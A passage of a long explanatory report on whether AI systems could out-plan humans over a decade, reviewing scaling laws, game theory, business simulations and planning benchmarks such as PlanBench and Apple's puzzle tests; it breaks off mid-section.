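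The calculation depends heavily on independence. If the outcomes of any two decisions have a correlation of ρ, then n decisions are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, 10,000 decisions count for about 99, and the chance of winning the majority falls from 98% to roughly 58%. A correlation that small would be hard to notice, and a business has many sources of much larger ones. A recession affects every shop in a chain, and one mistaken belief about customers can spoil thousands of pricing decisions.

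Irreversible losses can also cancel out a small edge. Suppose a firm gains or loses one unit of capital on each decision, wins 51% of the time and closes if it runs out. If it starts with k units, its probability of eventually going bankrupt is (0.49/0.51)^k, which is 67% for 10 units, 14% for 50 and 2% for 100. With the same skill, a firm is therefore much more likely to survive if it stakes a smaller share of its starting capital on each decision.

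Small advantages can matter more when success requires a long series of steps. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes this as a leaky pipeline, in which the result depends on many factors multiplied together. If a new product has to pass ten stages with an 80% chance at each, about 11% of products succeed. If the chance at each stage rises to 84%, about 17% succeed, so a 5% improvement at every stage produces 63% more successful products.

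In the ten-year contest, a machine could probably gain most from making many routine, nearly independent decisions, such as setting prices for thousands of products. But those are short-term tasks in Barak and Edelman's sense, and the human firm can hand them to its own AI systems. Choices such as which markets to enter are few, closely linked and hard to reverse. A small edge in those choices would seldom decide the outcome, so the AI firm would need a large edge to win.

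### A guarantee against any opponent

The weaker side has some protection in a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with a finite number of strategies has a value v. One player has a strategy that guarantees an average result of at least v whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that keeps that average from exceeding v. These strategies may involve random choices.

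In rock-paper-scissors, the value is zero and the safe strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. Against any move by the opponent, the average result is

(1/3)(+1) + (1/3)(0) + (1/3)(−1) = 0.

A superintelligence that knew about this strategy still could not win on average, because nothing in its opponent's play would help it guess the next move. If the rules favour one side, the safe strategy limits the other side's average losses to the value of the game but does not remove them.

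The guarantee is available only to a player who can find the safe strategy and follow it. People find it hard to choose at random even in rock-paper-scissors, and most interesting games are far more complicated. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used about 900 years of processor time to compute a nearly unbeatable strategy for a simple two-player form of poker. Chess also has a strategy that guarantees the game's value, but nobody has found it.

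If the ten-year contest were a game between two firms with identical options, a human firm that played the safe strategy would win at least half the time on average against any opponent. The machine's greater intelligence would help only by letting it exploit the human firm's departures from that strategy, so it could win nine contests in ten only if those departures were large enough.

The real contest differs from this in two ways. It has more than two competitors, and in a game with three or more players, no strategy is generally safe from the others acting together, intentionally or not. The competitors may also have different options, because a firm that can respond within minutes can do things a slower one can't. The theorem still rules out the common assumption that greater intelligence must always win in the end.

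### Simulated businesses

Simulations can directly compare how well people and AI run a company, although they compress years into hours. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a 2024 experiment in which people and OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as chief executives of a simulated car company. GPT-4o beat the human players on most measures of business performance, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner than the best human players because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand.

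The researchers predict that AI could replace some of the work of strategy consultants, but that human chief executives will do best by working with it. This is close to how Barak and Edelman describe the AI adviser. The players included students and bank executives, so the experiment did not test the AI against experienced leaders of car companies. The model is also more than two years old.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published a longer simulation called Vending-Bench in 2025. Language models ran an imaginary vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model made more money on average than the human player, but only one person played, which is too few for a reliable baseline. The models' results also varied widely from run to run. In the worst runs, a model might treat an order as delivered before it had arrived,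 act on that mistake and never recover.

Better long-range forecasts would not have prevented those failures. The models could have corrected the mistake by checking their stock, so the failure was in the feedback that lets a planner manage without long forecasts. The same weakness would do serious damage to a ten-year strategy, but it is a fault in particular systems and not a limit on what a machine could do.

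## Read a scaling law for a ceiling

The common form of a scaling law levels off at E, the error that no amount of computing power removes, so it can look like direct evidence of a ceiling. Whether it is evidence of a limit on planning depends on what the curve measures and how accurately we can estimate E.

### The floor in the Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law for language models is the one that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 models:

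L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having finite training data. If both were unlimited, L would equal E.

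In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. Their constants fit the data better, partly because the original fitting program had stopped too early.

| Constant | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
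| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Chinchilla, the model that gave the formula its name, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The refit puts its loss at

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data would bring this down to

1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.8862.

That takes about 100 times as much computing power and lowers the loss by only 4%, but it removes 56% of the gap between the loss and E. Chinchilla's loss is equivalent to a choice among 7.2 equally likely next tokens. The equivalent number would be 6.6 for the larger model and 6.2 for a model whose loss equals E.

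With the 2022 constants, the same increase takes the loss from 1.921 to 1.806, which is below the refit's floor of 1.817. The 2022 fit therefore predicts a loss that no model can reach if the refit is correct, even though both fits describe the same set of experiments.

Better fitting does not fully solve this problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard method to four published sets of results, then looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training run, the curves' predictions of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, the predictions of two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses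 with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got worse the further they were extrapolated beyond the fitted models.

The formula has been useful for a different purpose, deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and data. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that E drops out of that calculation because it is the same for every choice. The formula's success in choosing model size is therefore not evidence that its estimate of E is right.

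### Guessing words and making plans

According to Hoffmann and colleagues, E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, which is the irreducible error in predicting the next token from the text before it. In the refit, E is about 2.6 bits per token. The next word is almost certain after "the capital of France is", but several words are plausible after "my favourite colour is", and even a perfect predictor could only give each one the right probability.

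A model that reached E would therefore have hit a limit on predicting the next word, not on planning. For example, if a model were trained on records of amateur chess games, a perfect predictor of those records would assign blunders the same probability as amateurs make them. Its remaining loss would measure how varied the amateurs' moves are, not how well anyone could play.

A large improvement in planning can also have little effect on the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 decides whether a plan works, and a model's probability for the correct token rises from 10% to 90%. This lowers the average loss by ln 9 / 10,000 ≈ 0.0002, compared with 0.088 for the hundredfold increase in computing power above.

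*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people were consistently worse at predicting the next token in ordinary web text than even small models such as GPT-2-large. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that such models may still be poor at planning, and that they may have beaten people partly because they store more general knowledge. A model can therefore be superhuman at predicting text without being a superhuman planner, so a floor on prediction loss is a weak guide to how well a machine could plan.

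### Smooth loss and uneven success

Even if loss falls smoothly, success at a task can improve slowly, steadily or suddenly, depending on how researchers measure it. The chance of writing a whole answer correctly is the product of the chances of getting each token right. If the answer has k tokens, each with loss ℓ, that chance is e^(−kℓ). The table assumes that every tenfold increase in computing power halves ℓ.

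| Computing power | Loss per token | Chance of one correct token | Chance of a correct 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

A model's progress would appear to fade when measured on single tokens, but its score on whole answers would stay near zero and then rise rapidly. The same arithmetic can turn small gains per step into the ability to complete much longer tasks.

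Elo ratings often show steadier progress. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They rated the agents by running every pair through the same levels and counting the higher scorer as the winner. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. The Elo trend predicted results at much larger scales, but the trend in average game score did not. The researchers doubt that every environment has such a scaling law, because in Craftax the best model size did not always grow with computing power.

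A steady rise in Elo can also look like a ceiling if researchers report win rates instead. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 91%, an 800-point lead 99% and a 1,200-point lead 99.9%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this point about chess programs, which may keep improving long after they can beat any human.

### Board games measure planning directly

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. An existing program plays these boards perfectly, so he could measure how far each network was from the true ceiling.

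The best Hex networks gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute until they reached perfect play. By the Elo formula, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about 70% of games. Jones compares this with a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time, and *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives the equivalent slope as exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase. Extra training compute in Hex therefore improved the win rate slightly more than extra random draws would have.

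Every training run levelled off, often well short of perfect play, but larger networks improved further before they did. A curve fitted to one small network would therefore have put the ceiling too low. The final plateau was a real ceiling, which Jones could confirm because his best networks played about as well as the perfect player.

The compute needed for perfect play grew quickly with board size, as hardness theory would suggest. Each extra row and column multiplied it by seven. A 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics processor, so if the trend continued, a 13×13 board would take about 300 days.

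Jones also found that training could replace search. Ten times as much training compute let a network play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search per move, until there was no search left to remove. The exchange works in the other direction too, so a plateau measured with little search may disappear with more. A program described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, an average gain of about 320 points per tenfold increase. (These ratings come from games against versions of Stockfish, so they are not comparable with human ratings.)

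Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar trends in Connect Four and Pentago. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports their result as playing strength proportional to compute^0.55, which equals 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. It warns that the trends may not extend to chess and Go.

Some curves even turn downwards. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) describes networks for checkers and the board game Oware that got better with size up to a point and then got worse. The larger networks had apparently learned more about common endgame positions at the expense of the more important early ones. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the peak was not the limit of the game.

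### Ceilings in reinforcement learning for language models

Language models now learn much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) studying how the results grow with compute. They fitted this curve to a model's success rate R on maths problems:

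R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

In this formula, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000.

But the ceiling moved when the researchers changed the training recipe. Doing one part of the calculation with greater numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems, longer reasoning and a larger model also raised it. With the best settings combined, undoing any single one mostly affected speed and barely moved A. Even so, the ceiling is a limit of the recipe, including the choice of model, not of the task. All the problems have answers, so the mathematics doesn't prevent a better system from solving more than 61% of them.

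Barak and Edelman suggest that if AI improves mainly through more computing power, software updates alone can bring only limited gains. The precision fix is also relevant to this suggestion because it was a software change.

Estimating A from a short run is unreliable. For example, two curves with B = 1 might have possible gains of 40 and 80 percentage points, with C_mid at 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours respectively. After 1,000 GPU-hours they would have gained 3.6 and 3.8 points, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. After 100,000 GPU-hours they would have gained 36 and 67 points. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses a simpler curve with no ceiling for runs that have not yet levelled off.

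Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of curve. They trained one copy of a language model on maths and another on maths and programming, fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, and continued training to step 350. The curves were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, which curve looked right depended on the training data. The maths-only model stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the other model flattened on several tests, including one of planning. Predictions for planning and programming were also less reliable than those for maths.

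*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) tests planning more directly. It measures how many steps a model can look ahead in a proof, without writing anything down, to choose the right next step. Progress slowed along a curve that implied maximum lookaheads of 51, 82 and 235 steps for models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

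These ceilings depended on more than size. A different model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 98% accuracy on problems of up to 256 steps when the problems got gradually harder during training. When it was trained with the same compute on the full range of difficulty from the start, it levelled off at about 45%. The fitted maximums also apply only to a single pass, and a model that writes out intermediate steps can look further ahead.

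### An index cannot measure beyond its hardest questions

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Recent scores show no sign of levelling off. If they did level off, the benchmarks could be the cause.

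Indices of this kind usually assume that a model of capability c scores

1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

on a benchmark of difficulty d, where s sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark of 100 questions, going from 50 to 51 correct answers raises the estimate of c by 0.04/s. Going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70/s, so a single ambiguous question can matter a great deal. With a perfect score on every benchmark, any sufficiently large c fits equally well. The index then cannot distinguish a model that has just mastered the hardest questions from one that could do far more.

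Individual benchmarks have the same problem. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best scores attainable with a given amount of training compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimates were 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard maths problems. The researchers fitted curves that have to level off, which is sensible for scores that cannot exceed 100%, but it means the flattening is partly an assumption.

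### When a fitted ceiling counts as evidence

A fitted asymptote is evidence of a limit only if it persists when the method, data and metric change. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) explains that a single curve is hard to interpret because a better score may come from a higher ceiling, a faster approach to the same ceiling or a change in what the test measures.

Changing the method means trying a larger model, a different training procedure or more search. Changing the data means using new examples, or the same ones in a different order, to see whether the plateau moves. Changing the metric can reverse a result. Cheng and colleagues measured both the success rate for single attempts and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a set of competition maths problems, training raised the single-attempt rate but lowered the share solved within 1,024. On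 a puzzle called BoxNet, it raised both, from 3.8% to 9.9% for single attempts and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

A ceiling that remained after all these changes could still reflect a weakness that every method shares, so an independent bound is better evidence. Hex has such a bound because a program can play it perfectly. The ten-year business contest has no known bound of this kind, and nobody has a scaling curve for success at it. A sceptic who cites another curve that flattens would first have to show that it tracks how well a system can run a company.

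## Check whether a planning failure belongs to one generation of models

A failed test shows what one system did under one set of conditions. The failure is evidence of a limit on machine planning only if it recurs in later models and in fairer tests, or follows from a theorem that applies to the task. In the early 2020s, researchers found that language models failed at very small planning problems, and some concluded that the weakness was fundamental. Others have since repeated the measurements with newer models.

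### The PlanBench results

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced a set of planning tests for language models in *PlanBench* (2022). Many of the problems come from Blocks World, a block-stacking domain. These problems are small. An early version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes problems with at most five blocks, most of them solvable in eight steps or fewer.

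Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but replaces the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words. Conventional planning programs don't use the meanings of names, so the renaming does not affect them. If a language model does much worse on the renamed problems, it was probably relying on familiar wording.

The later version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 solved 17 of 600 disguised problems and GPT-3.5 solved one. Extra training on Blocks World examples did not help GPT-3 much, and it solved only 122 of 600 ordinary problems afterward.

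Kambhampati's explanation was that language models do "approximate retrieval", meaning they assemble a plan from similar text in their training data without working out whether each action is possible at that point in the plan. He also argued that a model, unlike a program that searches for a plan, does about the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question.

Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati repeated the test in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (a language model trained to write out long working before it answers). o1 solved 247 of 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems, averaging 82 seconds on each. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. The researchers still held that approximate retrieval alone could not solve planning in general, but they treated reasoning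 models as a separate, open question.

Scores also depended on the prompt's wording. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on PlanBench's Blocks World problems when the prompt asked for the plan as plain text. That request should not change a model's ability to plan, so some of the measured failure came from the test.

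### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Sceptics can also cite theorems about transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. Each layer works on all the tokens at once.

Computer scientists describe this kind of computation with circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The circuits can use "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, which output the value that most of their inputs have. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, if the precision of its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm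 of the input's length.

Five cups stand in a row, and someone swaps pairs of them n times. The task is to say where the first cup ends up. Most theorists believe this problem is outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, any transformer that has to answer immediately will get some lists of swaps wrong once the lists are long enough. But a transformer that can write down the order of the cups after each swap can solve the problem in n easy steps.

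Guhao Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same is true of evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. If a similar conjecture holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers directly must grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's length. A transformer of fixed size can solve both kinds of problem if it writes out its working. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues proved that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems grew.

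How much chain of thought helps depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out most of the following results in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects them. The results are for slightly different idealised versions of a transformer.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
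|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything that takes time proportional to n, and nothing that needs more than n² |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

A transformer that writes enough steps therefore has the same limits as an ordinary computer. Like any other program, it cannot solve every planning problem in polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training might fail to find them.

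The TC⁰ result doesn't explain the early PlanBench failures either. It concerns problems that grow without limit, and a circuit of fixed depth could store the answers to every problem with five blocks. Kambhampati is right that a model does the same amount of computation for each token, but it can do more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens.

### Apple's puzzles

Reasoning models do write many steps, so their failures might be more telling. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several of them at Apple, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

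- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping has N red and N blue counters in a row with one empty space between the colours. The solver has to make them change sides by sliding and jumping, without moving any counter backwards.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
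- Blocks World was a version with three stacks and a fixed pattern of starting positions and goals.

A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond some size both kinds scored close to zero.

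| Puzzle | Fewest moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ᴺ − 1 | From about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 | About 4 counters of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to N | About 30 blocks |

As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but close to the collapse they began to write less, even though most were far below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues called this a fundamental limitation and suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

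The data from Shojaee and colleagues give reasons for doubt. The models could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but failed at around the fourth move of River Crossing. They suggest that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If so, more training on such puzzles could fix the problem. The drop in effort was also strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which points to differences in training.

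### Which objections hold

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. He credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of his objections is plainly right, that Apple counted failures on unsolvable puzzles against the models. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a later version, but the collapse remains because it began at three pairs, where a solution exists.

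Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long. A Tower of Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens has no room for the 8,191 moves that 13 disks require. Some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggested that the models stop before they have to. Stopping early does not explain the errors Apple recorded, however. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

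A third possibility is bad luck. Models usually choose each token at random, weighted by their estimated probabilities, so a long answer contains many chances for an unlucky choice. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at "temperature zero", a setting that always takes the most probable token. Performance on Tower of Hanoi still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine.

Setting the temperature to zero removes bad luck in sampling, but errors can still build up over many steps because the most probable token can also be wrong. DeepSeek advises against temperature zero for this model because it can cause endless repetition. That may be why the model failed at four-block Blocks World puzzles at this setting, after solving 44% of them with random sampling.

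Lawsen's last main objection concerns the form of the answer. He asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't test reasoning. Both points are fair. The programs show that the models could state a correct method, which is enough for someone who only needs the puzzle solved. But they don't show that the models could carry out the method themselves, which is what Apple was testing.

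Apple had also put the solution method in the prompt, and the models did no better. The Tower of Hanoi result is good evidence that the models are weak at following instructions step by step. The Checker Jumping result is much weaker evidence of this, because the supplied method was to try possible moves and back up at dead ends. A model that followed it might have to try far more than 24 moves.

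### The puzzles again, three months later

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues ran two of the puzzles on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep answers short, they asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so answer length was not the main cause of the collapse there. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often going back and forth between legal positions without making progress.

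River Crossing gave the opposite result. When the test included only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with boats that held two or four people, and it reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The hardest case was five pairs in a boat for three, which has very few solutions.

Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but the solution only repeats one simple procedure, because one pair can stay with the boat and take the others across one pair at a time without separating anyone from their agent. The result does show that the model could produce nearly 200 correct moves in a row, so a long answer alone did not make it fail. Size is a poor measure of difficulty here, and a collapse at a certain size in one puzzle doesn't establish a general limit on planning.

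### PlanBench again

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have since extended their tests to newer models and included Mystery Blocksworld. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

| Model, without a planning program | Mystery Blocksworld problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023 test) | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 (2023 test) | 3% |
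| o1 (2024 test) | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 97% |

The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, and because La Malfa and colleagues used three runs of 50 problems and had a language model grade the answers. When they graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score varied by six percentage points, which is far too little to account for the gap between the two newest models.

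GPT-5.4's low score is puzzling because the smaller, older GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on four PlanBench tasks where GPT-5.4 averaged 28%. GPT-5.4 may have scored lower because it wrote out less reasoning under the settings used, but La Malfa and colleagues do not test this. Whatever the cause, Gemini-3-flash is also a language model, so its score refutes the claim that no language model can solve these problems.

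The study mainly tested a combined system, in which a language model translates the problem into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and a conventional planner solves it. With this system, GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld rose to 100%. An AI system that contains a language model therefore does not necessarily share the weaknesses the model has when it works alone.

### A harder test with new problems

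PlanBench's tasks are small and have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since extended to 2026 models, avoids both weaknesses with 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include stacking blocks (Blocks World), running a lift and coordinating planetary rovers. The largest Blocks World task had 477 blocks, and some tasks had known plans of more than 1,000 steps.

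Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the rules in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. A validation program checked every action in every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. The researchers compared the models with three conventional planners, which had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory for each task. The researchers also ran all the tasks again with every name replaced by a random string.

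| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small enough to be due to chance, and it comes from two domains with repetitive plans, making sandwiches for children with allergies and collecting spanners to tighten nuts. Without those two domains, Scorpion Maidu leads by 181 to 156. Gemini also solved only 16 of the 45 rover tasks, while LAMA solved 34. It is safer to describe Gemini as roughly level overall, with different strengths, than as better.

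The results on the scrambled tasks matter more, because lower scores on scrambled names had been the main evidence for approximate retrieval. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its score when the names changed, GPT-5 lost 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. Dependence on familiar words has therefore shrunk a lot but not disappeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning on the scrambled tasks and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit, so a higher limit might have raised its score.

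The model probably didn't succeed mainly by recognising familiar puzzles under the disguise. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four domains, including Blocks World and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. Scrambling reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group. If recognition had been the main reason for its success, it should have lost far more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise.

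GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift task, which is longer than the shortest solution to Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. The two tasks do not test quite the same ability, because carrying passengers one after another is more forgiving than Tower of Hanoi, but GPT-5's plan shows that the collapse Apple found after about 100 moves is not a general property of language models.

Conventional planners still have two clear advantages over language models. They often solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. They are also still decisively ahead when the task demands the shortest plan, according to Corrêa and colleagues. In Blocks World, Gemini often put every block on the table first, which can waste moves. Some conventional planners can guarantee the shortest plan, but no known method that relies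 only on a language model's output can.

### Short-sighted first steps

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that models fail on long tasks because step-by-step reasoning picks whichever action looks best now, and that better reasoning of the same kind cannot fix this. Suppose a model gives action A a score of 0.6 and action B a score of 0.4, but only B leads to a reward later. A planner that follows the scores takes A and gets nothing, however large B's reward is. Keeping several candidate plans doesn't guarantee success, because the planner may discard the right one before its value becomes apparent.

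They tested this mainly on questions that require following a chain of links through a database, for example from a film to its director and from there to the director's home town. Every question had a path to the answer. The researchers built traps into the first step, in the form of links that looked promising but led to the wrong part of the database. They compared four ways of choosing links:

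| Method | Fell for the trap | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking link at each step | 56% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Several candidate paths, same scores | 72% | 2.0 | 11% |
| Short lookahead | 24% | 2.8 | 22% |
| FLARE | 18% | 3.2 | 30% |

FLARE, the researchers' own method, is a closed-loop planner, meaning it takes one action and then plans again. Before each action, it simulates several possible continuations, usually three steps long, scores where they lead and uses those scores to revise its estimate of the first action. On the hardest of three sets of questions, it raised average accuracy from 60% to 72%. All the methods performed about equally well when forced to take the right first step and failed when forced into the trap, which is strong evidence that early choices caused many of the errors.

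The claim about reasoning in general is less secure. The proof covers planners that score each action without examining its consequences, but a model can write out the consequences of several actions before choosing one. Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that training can teach a model to do something similar. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE.

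The models in the study, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, also date from 2024. Corrêa and colleagues' Sokoban tasks offer some evidence about newer models, because one short-sighted move, such as pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck, can make a puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 tasks, and the best conventional planner solved 22. Short-sightedness may still be a weakness, but newer models can avoid it on some problems, and explicit lookahead reduces it in older ones.

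A sceptic about the ten-year business contest can't rely on the early planning failures, because later models have overcome most of them and the AI firm could also use conventional planners. The newer scores don't show that the AI firm would win either. Every task in Corrêa and colleagues' test came with a complete list of facts and rules, nothing happened by chance, and no competitor responded to the plan.

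## Read failure rates on long tasks

A system that is reliable at each step can still fail a long task, because every step is another chance to go wrong. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument against language models in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it.) If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing repairs a mistake, n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

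### How far small errors reach

Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the number of steps that a system completes half the time:

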